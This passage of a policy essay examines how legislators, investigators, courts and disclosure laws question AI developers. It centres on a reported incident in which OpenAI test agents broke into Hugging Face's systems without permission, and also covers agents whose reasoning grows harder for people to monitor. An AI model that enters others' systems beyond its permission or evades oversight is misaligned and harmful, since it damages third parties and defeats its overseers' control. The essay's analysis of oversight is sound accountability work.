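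He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier and described as "less monitorable". METR and Redwood had been able to reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning in a form people could mostly follow. If future models don't do this, even investigators with generous terms will find out less.

Hawley wrote on the same day, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He called it reckless to have kept testing after the agents' behaviour came to light. Stanciuc noted that the evidence for this was in OpenAI's own report. Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. He also requested documents, including internal communications, as he had over Meta's chatbot rules a year earlier. A company can't answer a request for internal messages with a link to a blog post. OpenAI told the press that it had conducted "an extensive investigation"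 and published a detailed report.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever answered Casar's second letter, Blumenthal or Hawley.

### A hearing without OpenAI

The subcommittee that Hawley chairs held its hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Hawley, unlike Casar, could have sought a subpoena.

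The most specific figures about the break-in came from METR's president, Chris Painter. His counts of the agents and their messages matched those in METR's August report, which the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) had covered the day after it came out. Liu also reports that Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas Wijk and colleagues wrote "tens of thousands". Painter may have meant only part of the test. OpenAI had no witness in the room to clear this up.

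Senators who had not read a long technical report heard its main findings from someone who could explain them. They also got useful answers on other subjects. Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something they could not fully understand. The answer was specific, and other researchers with access to the model could check it.

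Hawley was more interested in who should pay for the damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already apply. He urged them to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. Other senators discussed whether stricter rules would let China get ahead.

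None of the witnesses could explain why OpenAI's on-call staff had let the test run on 27 June, or who had approved the restart on 7 July. Daniel Kokotajlo also testified, but he had left OpenAI in 2024. If Altman or the head of OpenAI's security team had testified, the questioners could at least have asked them.

### The lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the company violated the state's law against unauthorised computer access. LASST is seeking an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports, citing *WIRED*.

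If the judge lets the case go ahead, LASST's lawyers could use discovery to demand the logs that OpenAI did not give Casar. They could also question the on-call staff under oath about the alert of 27 June, which METR, Redwood and the senators could not do. They would have less reason to ask how training had made the agents so persistent, because the claim concerns access to computers. A protective order might also keep much of what they found from the public.

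LASST isn't asking for damages, so OpenAI can't end the case just by paying, the way Anthropic ended the authors' case. It could still settle by promising to keep its agents out of other companies' systems, and the logs would then probably stay private.

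## Why some questioning yields facts and some is theatre

The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in could ask anything, but OpenAI didn't have to answer. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research read the agents' transcripts, but they had agreed to keep to seven questions. How much a questioner learns might depend on access to documents, the power to compel answers, a penalty for lying, technical knowledge, time for follow-up questions, and independence from the company. Two older American inquiries, into banks in the 1930s and tobacco companies in 1994, help test which of these matter because much of what the companies knew has since become public.

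### Why dodging works

Politicians leave many questions unanswered. Peter Bull, a psychologist, analysed 33 television interviews with four British party leaders, including Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock. He counted a response as a reply only if it gave the information the interviewer had asked for. On average, the leaders replied to 46% of questions. David Cameron replied to 34% in the 2015 election campaign, according to the University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister*. In parliament, May answered 11% of the questions the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, asked her over 23 sessions.

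These figures measure evasion, not dishonesty, since someone can answer a question falsely or have a good reason for refusing to answer it. The University of York also distinguishes open evasion from covert evasion, in which the speaker appears to answer. Murati evaded openly when she declined to go into details about Shutterstock. Covert evasion is harder for viewers to notice.

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton tested how often people fail to notice that a speaker has dodged a question. They showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. Some viewers heard the moderator ask a speaker about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drugs, but the speaker gave both groups the same answer about universal health care. Viewers then picked the moderator's question from a list of four. In the health care group, 85% picked correctly, compared with only 45%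 in the drugs group. Most of those in the drugs group who picked wrongly thought the question had been about health care.

Viewers' success depended heavily on what they were paying attention to.

| Viewers who saw the dodge | Share who remembered the real question |
|---|---|
| Told to notice how much they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Given no particular task | 39% |
| Told to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
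| Saw the question on screen during the answer (a separate experiment) | 88% |

A blatant dodge is riskier. When the question was about the War on Terror, 70% of listeners remembered the question, and they trusted and liked the speaker less. But in another experiment, people gave a speaker who dodged smoothly a higher rating (3.2 out of 6) than one who answered the question asked with many pauses and "um"s (2.8). An executive might make a better impression by evading a question fluently than by struggling to answer it.

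The experiments tested whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing the evasion, and people who guessed would have been right a quarter of the time. The evasive answers also changed the subject fairly sharply. An AI executive who is asked about spending on safety and talks about the importance of safety stays much closer to the question, so viewers would probably miss the dodge even more often.

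Broadcasters can easily reduce the problem by keeping the full question on screen. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" may even help the speaker. The same would apply to a caption such as "AI safety".

### Ferdinand Pecora and the bankers

In March 1932, more than two years after the Wall Street crash, the Senate told its banking committee to investigate the stock market. The committee made little progress for eleven months. Bankers refused to hand over records, and witnesses easily evaded its lawyers' questions, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, who was its fourth chief counsel, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

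Pecora subpoenaed the records of the country's largest financial institutions, and his staff and he read thousands of documents to prepare for the testimony. Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, then admitted that he had made more than $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold bank stock to a relative at a loss that year to avoid income tax. Pecora also got him to concede that the bank's loans to Cuban sugar companies had been bad. When those loans defaulted, the bank had issued $50 million in stock and used the money to buy into the sugar industry without telling investors. Mitchell resigned soon afterwards. Congress relied heavily on the hearings when it separated commercial from investment banking in 1933 and passed a law on stock exchanges in 1934.

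Pecora also had time to persist. Time's *Wealth on Trial* reported that when he questioned the banker J. P. Morgan, he "never dropped a question until he got his answer". Even so, most of the facts came from Morgan's partner George Whitney, who seemed to know more about the firm. A committee that wanted to know why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July might likewise learn more from the engineers on duty than from Altman.

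Pecora's hearings were still a show, but a theatrical hearing can produce facts if the questioner has done the reading first. He called famous bankers partly because he expected them to attract the press, and newspapers put the investigation on their front pages every day. People who had lost their savings wrote to the committee to urge it to continue.

In early 1933, Franklin Roosevelt also became president, the Democrats took over the Senate, and the committee widened its inquiry to private banking, so the comparison can't prove that Pecora's documents caused the difference. But the Supreme Court had confirmed in 1927 that Congress could compel witnesses to testify, so a lack of legal power was probably not the earlier lawyers' main problem.

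### Seven tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. The transcript is in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Representative Ron Wyden asked them, "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" and wanted a yes or no. Six said they believed it was not addictive. The other, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, replied that cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because they did not intoxicate people. Wyden said time was short and took that as a no.

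Wyden asked about beliefs, which made the answers hard to disprove. The word "addictive" was also open to argument. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, the company claimed that year that scientists had no agreed definition, and that whether a substance was addictive was therefore more a matter of opinion than of fact. Waxman's problem was that he asked William Campbell of Philip Morris several things in one long speech, and Campbell answered, "Is there a question, sir?"

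Campbell called the hearing "theater bordering on circus", the Los Angeles Times reported the next day in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). But the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over research and internal memos.

Within days, someone leaked documents from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, to Congress and the press, according to reports quoted by Truth or Fiction. In one from 1963, the company's top lawyer described nicotine as an addictive drug. The company's chief executive had just sworn that he believed it was not addictive. In a letter reproduced by PBS, Representative Marty Meehan told the Justice Department that the new evidence strongly suggested perjury. All seven executives left the industry.

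The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in September 1999 without indicting any of the tobacco chiefs, and sued the companies instead. *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden* (1999) cites internal documents as the basis for alleging that tobacco chiefs agreed in 1954 on a long-term public relations campaign. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to lie about the risks of smoking (CancerNetwork, *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*). Several tobacco chiefs had already conceded to Congress in 1998 that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused disease, according to Nautilus.

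Campbell had also made two claims in 1994 that were less famous but easier to check, because factory records could contradict them. He said that Philip Morris measured nicotine at only two points during manufacturing, and that it had never used certain patents except to lower nicotine levels. In 1995 Waxman told the House that he had evidence that the company manipulated nicotine. But he complained, in a speech available from govinfo, the government's document site, that Philip Morris had refused nearly all the documents he had asked for. He could no longer call its witnesses either, because the Republicans had won the House and the investigation had apparently stopped.

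In October 2021 House Democrats questioned oil executives about climate disinformation, and many hoped the hearing would match the 1994 tobacco hearing. The Intercept's *Congress Outmatched by Oil Executives* (2021) suggested the next day that the Democrats might have failed to deliver a turning point. Someone judging the tobacco hearing after one day could easily have reached the same verdict.

### Which conditions matter most

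Documents seem to matter most. Pecora had them before he asked his questions and got admissions on the spot, while the tobacco executives' denials seriously hurt them only after documents leaked. Signed papers similarly helped Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements.

The power to compel is valuable mainly because it produces documents. But a committee that has this power and doesn't use it, as Hawley's didn't with Altman, may learn no more than a committee without it. The power also passes to whichever party wins the next election, which is how Waxman lost it.

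Penalties for lying are weaker than they look. Proving what each tobacco executive believed would have been hard, so an oath may mostly encourage witnesses to word their answers carefully. Mitchell probably admitted as much as he did because Pecora already had the records. He then lost his job because of public disapproval, though he had broken no law, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

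Technical knowledge helps a questioner recognise a bad answer. A pharmacologist in Wyden's place could have asked Johnston why a drug has to intoxicate people to be addictive. But preparation can make up for some gaps in knowledge, as it did for Pecora, a prosecutor with no career in banking.

Wyden also needed more time. House rules already let a committee give its staff lawyers up to an hour in total to question a witness, divided equally between the parties. An hour with one lawyer who has read the documents would probably be more useful than a dozen five-minute turns, but members would have to give up their time on camera, and Park's research on grandstanding suggests why they might not want to.

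The evidence on whether independence helps questioners is mixed. Casar was independent of OpenAI but learned little, whereas METR and Redwood relied on the company's cooperation and learned a great deal about the subjects it had agreed to discuss. A questioner who depends on a company can still find things out, but the company will influence what they can learn.

All this rests on a handful of cases, and people remember Pecora because he succeeded. Other inquiries may have had subpoenas, documents and plenty of time and still found nothing.

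### Making a question harder to dodge

If a legislator asks a developer, "Are your AI agents under control?", almost any executive could sincerely say yes. Three changes to the question would make the answer possible to disprove.

1. **Ask for a fact.** "How often have your agents done something they had no permission to do?" This is better, but the executive can say "very rarely".
2. **Define the event and the period.** "From 1 January to 30 June 2026, how many times did an agent inside your company reach the internet or enter another computer system without permission? Include tests." Now the answer should be a number, though only the company can count.
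3. **Ask for the record and an outside check.** "Which log does that number come from, and will you let the state auditor compare it with 100 alerts that she picks at random?"

If a company says there were twelve cases and an auditor finds a thirteenth, the company's answer was false. METR and Redwood's random check of OpenAI's transcripts worked in much the same way.

The number would still leave out anything the company failed to notice. A good follow-up question would be how many of the twelve cases outsiders noticed first. A better-worded question can also go unanswered. Casar asked OpenAI for a similar figure and did not get one.

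Wyden could have improved his question in the same way by asking, "Has anyone at your company ever written that nicotine is addictive?" Brown & Williamson's executive would have had to say yes, deny it and risk contradiction within days, or admit that he didn't know. If he didn't know, Wyden could have asked for a search of the files.

### Good reasons for silence

A developer that refuses to answer may have a good reason. Until the companies involved had fixed the flaws, a precise description of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face could have helped criminals do the same. Details of training methods can help competitors. And now that LASST has sued OpenAI, anything OpenAI's staff say about the alert of 27 June could become evidence, so the company's lawyers will probably tell them to say as little as possible.

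Companies can also abuse these reasons. At the tobacco hearing, Johnston refused to provide material he called "proprietary", and Waxman threatened him with a subpoena. Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco would not name his products' ingredients, but assured the subcommittee that the company believed none of them harmed consumers, which his listeners had no way to check.

The remedy depends on why a company withholds an answer. If the reason is security, a committee can hear the details in a closed session and then publish a list of the questions the company answered. It can also set a date for disclosure. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a similar delay would suit many questions about a break-in.

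Trade secrets are harder because they may never expire. A regulator can inspect them in confidence, but that alone doesn't inform the public. According to the testimony in Frontline, cigarette makers had been giving the health department lists of their ingredients since 1984, and had told it the quantities in confidence. The public would learn more if regulators could say publicly whether a company's claims match what they have seen. Many questions can also be answered with a total, such as the number of times a developer's agents have escaped, and a competitor would learn little from that.

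A developer facing a lawsuit has some reason to be careful when explaining decisions, such as why the on-call staff let a test continue. It has much less reason to withhold a date or a number, which the other side's lawyers can demand anyway.

### Disclosure laws

A law can require developers to answer some questions before anyone asks. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

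The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses two recurring problems with voluntary answers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so an executive's answer on a podcast could be illegal even without an oath. A company that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so the state's attorney general could check the redactions later.

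The attorney general can seek a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic paid to settle with the authors. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It would also have made public the risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Under the final law, companies instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

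The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap in the law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, which usually means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in losses. The definition also includes models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Legislators had narrowed parts of the definition to incidents that cause actual harm, so the earlier version might have come closer to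 covering the break-in.

Even if the law had applied, OpenAI's report would have been exempt from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised totals, which the state must start to produce in 2027. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a report could describe a flaw that others can still exploit. But because the totals won't name companies, people can't use them to work out which developer to question.

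In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will matter in other states and abroad.

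### Investigating AI incidents like plane crashes

Disclosure laws mostly leave it to the company to describe what went wrong. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent. It is separate from the aviation regulator, chooses what to examine, and can issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers lend their engineers, who know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers, and the board writes the conclusions. The board publishes its report, but nobody may use it as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to keep quiet.

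METR has called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst AI incidents. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, far longer than the six days it spent at OpenAI. A board with legal powers could have insisted on access to the unreleased model and looked at the warnings in May.

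In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, its closest attempt to apply the crash investigators' model to computing. The board could not subpoena anyone, but Microsoft cooperated when the board examined a 2023 break-in by Chinese hackers. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. Microsoft corrected an inaccurate blog post about the cause after the board repeatedly asked about it. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members.

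A crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one who knows that an agent escaped. An AI board would therefore need a law that requires developers to report more kinds of incident than California's does. The board would also have to hire people who understand these models, and developers can pay them far more.

### Public questions and professional questioners

A simpler reform is to publish every question in full beside the company's reply and mark any left unanswered. Casar did part of this when he listed the gaps in OpenAI's first response. A committee could keep such a list up to date for years, and reporters and later witnesses could use it. The experiments on dodging suggest that keeping the exact question in view would help readers notice an evasion. But a company can tolerate an embarrassing list, as OpenAI seems to have done.

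A citizens' assembly could also choose the subjects and leave the questioning to a trained lawyer. British public inquiries already do something similar. One investigated how the Post Office used faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of its branch managers. The inquiry's barristers questioned a former Post Office chief executive for most of three days in 2024, with her emails on the screen. Lawyers for the branch managers also questioned her. The inquiry could compel witnesses and documents.

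No one appears to have tried letting a citizens' panel direct counsel with subpoena power in questioning an AI developer. Residents chosen by lottery might decide that they most want to know how often agents escape. Counsel would subpoena the logs and draft precise questions, and the residents would then read the answers and tell counsel what to pursue. The residents would need to see some of the documents before choosing their subjects, because nobody in Belgium or Switzerland could have known to ask about a message board that only OpenAI knew existed.

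## Whether these intermediaries represent the public

If a citizens' panel directed a lawyer's questions to a developer, people outside the panel could still ask what right it had to speak for them, just as they could ask this of senators and reporters.

### Votes, likeness and results

Voters choose legislators and can remove them, so legislators have the strongest formal claim to speak for the public. But each legislator's voters come from one country, and often from a small part of it. At the May 2025 hearing on the AI race, 22 senators questioned Altman and the other witnesses, according to Lima-Strong's transcript. They included a senator from Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people, but none from California, which has about one in nine Americans and OpenAI's headquarters.

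AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September, found that 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

An assembly chosen by lottery can resemble the public fairly well, though its small size limits how closely. But its members are unelected, which matters little while they only give advice. If a developer had to obey a panel of 40, people who disliked the result couldn't vote the members out.

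Journalists have no mandate from the public, and few newsrooms resemble the population, so their claim to represent the public depends on what they do for people. After Kelsey Piper's articles, for example, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. Pitkin thought a representative must also be responsive to the people represented. Readers can complain to a newspaper or cancel a subscription, but many of the people a story affects have never bought the paper.

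### Claiming to speak for people

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that somebody makes, which doesn't have to start with an election. The claimant says who a group is and what it needs, and offers to represent it. An audience then accepts or rejects the offer. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to.

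Developers also claim to act for the public. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so it was fair for Anderson Cooper to ask who had elected Altman and Amodei.

For Saward, a claim to represent people gains democratic legitimacy when those people accept it and are free to judge it for themselves. They have to know about the claim and be able to object. The Belgian citizens' panel does poorly by this standard because so few journalists came. Most Belgians probably never learned that 60 people were speaking for them, so they could neither accept nor reject the claim. Senators do better because their hearings are public and they face voters afterwards, though hardly anyone votes on AI alone.

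Acceptance can be hard to recognise, however. Many people subscribe to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, but that doesn't make him their representative, because they may just like the interviews.

### Should everyone else defer to a panel?

Hélène Landemore, who proposed the global assembly on AI, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery can be more democratic than an election because it gives everyone the same chance of a seat, while elections favour people who are confident, well connected or already known. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that a group whose members think differently can outperform a group of similar experts. A panel that includes a nurse and a truck driver might therefore notice harms that a panel of engineers would miss.

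In practice, the equal chance applies mostly to being invited. In French-speaking Switzerland, very few of the people invited were willing and free to attend.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a well-chosen panel resembles the public at first, but no longer thinks like it once the members have heard evidence and changed their minds, as they are meant to. A citizen who disagrees with the panel's conclusion can't assume that she would have reached it too, because people with her values may have been in the minority. If she has to go along with it anyway, she is deferring blindly to people she can't hold to account.

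The Belgian panel illustrates her point, because its members came to see AI as much less of a threat to employment than they had at the start. If the panel's decisions had been binding, a Belgian translator who still expected to lose work to AI would have had to accept the judgement of people who had largely stopped worrying about it, possibly because of who had spoken to them.

Landemore could reply that citizens already defer to parliaments, whose members also learn things that voters don't. She wants assemblies to be open to outside arguments and is willing to combine them with referendums. Lafont doesn't want to abolish panels. She thinks they can start a public debate, or show officials that people who have studied a subject disagree with current policy.

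Lafont's objection is much weaker when a panel only asks questions. If the panel demands a developer's error rates, the translator doesn't have to defer to anyone, because she gets the same figures as everybody else and can draw her own conclusions. Giving a panel the power to demand answers would therefore be easier to justify than giving it the power to set rules.

### Lippmann, Dewey and the experts

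The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of a world they can't observe, and that newspapers could not correct those pictures well enough. He wanted experts to organise the facts for those who governed. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he left ordinary people a small role, mainly supporting or opposing those in charge when a dispute became a crisis.

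The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but warned in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who lose touch with everyone else become a class with its own interests. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if a shoemaker knows best how to fix it. His remedy was better public discussion, informed by experts' findings.

The investigation at OpenAI partly supports both men. Few members of the public could have worked out how to check whether the company had handed over nearly all the relevant transcripts. But METR admitted that it depends on good relationships with developers, the kind of separate interest that worried Dewey.

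A common compromise is to give panels the questions about values and experts the questions about facts. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends this, with a learning phase first, but concedes that nobody can fully separate the two. For example, anyone deciding how often a model may fail a safety test before its developer has to hold it back must know what a failure means and judge how much risk is acceptable. The foundation, which favours such panels, also says that randomly chosen groups have a record of good decisions on highly technical subjects. It cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body, but doesn't explain how it judged the decisions to be good.

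### What people worry about and what senators asked

If Dewey was right, legislators should at least ask about the problems people experience. Comparing surveys with a hearing transcript is a rough way to check whether they do.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the priorities people gave in the AP-NORC survey. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about safety standards in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September. In March, Quinnipiac had surveyed people about data centres, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

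| Subject | US adults in 2026 | The 22 senators in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important | One asked about "the singularity" |
| Protecting workers | About 80% call it extremely or very important | One asked about job losses |
| Independent safety standards | 86% would make companies meet them | One asked about voluntary outside testing |
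| Data centres | 65% oppose one in their community | At least eight asked about energy or data centres, two of them about household bills |
| Competing with China | Slightly under half call it extremely or very important | Between eight and twelve, depending on how strictly one counts, asked about China, exports or competitiveness |

Gary Peters asked Altman about job losses. He recalled Altman telling him in his office the year before that "upwards of 70% of jobs could be limited by AI" ("limited" may be a mishearing of "eliminated" in the transcript). Altman replied that nobody knew how fast the change would come, and that the best thing companies could do was give people AI tools early so that they could adapt. He gave no figure and made no new commitment. Peters didn't ask where the 70% had come from or whether Altman still believed it.

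Tim Sheehy opened the questioning by joking that he slept better about Terminator and Skynet knowing that these witnesses were at the wheel. He then asked each of them to say, in five words or fewer, what they needed from the government to win. John Fetterman later raised the singularity, the idea that AI might start improving itself beyond human understanding. Altman said that people had to approach such change "with humility and some caution", and Fetterman did not ask what that caution would involve.

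Several senators asked about standards, but often as a way to speed up the industry. Maria Cantwell wanted the government's standards agency, NIST, to help companies "move much faster". Altman told her he didn't think NIST's standards were necessary, while the other three witnesses said they were.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In her two turns at the hearing, Amy Klobuchar, one of his senators, asked about false answers, deepfakes and pay for news publishers, among other things, but not about jobs.

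This comparison is a little unfair to the senators. Their Commerce Committee hearing was about competition, and it took place ten months before the earliest survey in the table and more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, Americans were already uneasy. *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center report (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), found in June 2025 that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Hawley's hearing in September 2026, on uncontrolled agents and who should pay for the damage they do, was much closer to what people said they wanted.

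Surveys also exaggerate how much people care, because respondents can call every item on a list very important. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A senator who spends five minutes asking AI developers about electricity bills may therefore understand voters' priorities quite well.

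A hearing entirely about rogue agents would not match the public's fears either. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. The Government Accountability Office's test, in which chatbots produced plans for terrorist attacks, addressed the more common worry.

Nobody at the May 2025 hearing asked about advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI began testing in early 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that 46% of people said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

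### What governments did with people's comments

Governments can also ask people directly what they want. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three requests for public comment on AI.

| Government | Open for comment | Comments | Largest group of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics, 57.5% |
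| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% |

The researchers sorted the respondents into groups, then examined how each government had publicised its request, what background material it had provided and whether there was evidence that officials had used the comments. They then placed each government on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. All three had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but the researchers judged that none had been responsive.

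The American request drew responses from about one person in a million. It contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the comment period began but didn't attach it to the announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The final version came out six days after the period closed, with the same structure and no indication of what the comments had changed.

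The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and an online town hall. Its interim response linked submissions to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. Colombia's science ministry told the researchers by email that its staff had worked relevant contributions into the final plan. Aaronson and Moreno relied on what governments had documented, so they could have missed changes that officials made without explaining them. Still, they show that people who commented usually had no way to find out whether their comments had made any difference.

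A government that followed the comments closely would not necessarily have represented the public either. In the United States, anonymous respondents strongly favoured open-source AI. They may have been right, but people who answer a technical notice in the government's official journal are not a representative sample of the population.

### Who pays the questioners

Developers and their investors spend money on the elections that decide which legislators question them. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First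 Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic's preferred policies may be better for the public, but it is also a developer paying to influence who makes the rules.

Critics of the industry have also funded people working in legislators' offices. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, cites a *Politico* report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, had largely created the institute.

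Tani writes mainly about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and *The Verge*. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helped fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure.

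Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a "strict firewall" separated its donors from its fellows' work and that newsrooms had complete control over assignments. He accused OpenAI of attacking the reporter instead of answering the findings, and OpenAI's complaint was indeed about the funding rather than the facts. Tani also notes that some fellows had written favourably about AI or critically about Anthropic. But even with a firewall, a donor still has some influence, because it has helped to decide that a newsroom will have another reporter covering AI. Tani thinks editors should be more cautious about such arrangements. His employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and published none of the fellow's work.

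AI companies also pay for journalism projects and sign deals for publishers' data, according to Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026). It cites reporting that the *Washington Post* ran editorials in favour of data centres, often without clearly disclosing that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which operates many of them. But the *Post*'s reporters also went through thousands of pages of Anthropic's court documents, so an owner's interests don't necessarily control everything a newspaper does.

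Developers have also paid for some efforts to collect the public's views. OpenAI, for example, funded ten outside teams. A good panel is expensive, and the money has to come from somewhere. The organisers could publish the contract and let participants add subjects to the agenda. A developer could also pay into a common fund and leave the choice of questions to people it can't remove.

Disclosing a reporter's funding helps readers decide how carefully to check a story, but the credibility of a story backed by documents depends much less on anyone's motives. Even if the industry's critics had paid a reporter to find Meta's chatbot rules, the content of the rules would have been the same.

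### People outside the United States

Brad Smith of Microsoft told senators in May 2025 that 4% of the world's people live in the United States, 18% in China and 78% elsewhere. He was talking about markets, and argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the AI race. Senator Andy Kim asked how Congress could speed up that adoption. No senator asked what people in other countries might want to know about the AI companies.

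Many political theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, wherever they live. By that standard, someone in Kenya who loses work to an American model should have a say in its developer's decisions, but they cannot vote for the senators who can subpoena that developer.

Poushter and colleagues found that, across 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In India, 89% trusted their own government to do so, although American developers' headquarters and most of their senior staff are outside its jurisdiction.

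Governments of large markets have some leverage over foreign developers. Altman complained to Eric Schmitt that "not available in the EU" had become something of a joke at OpenAI, because European rules delayed its new products. Smith told Todd Young that most American companies of any size follow European privacy law at home too, because it is more efficient. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, without requiring anyone to appear in person.

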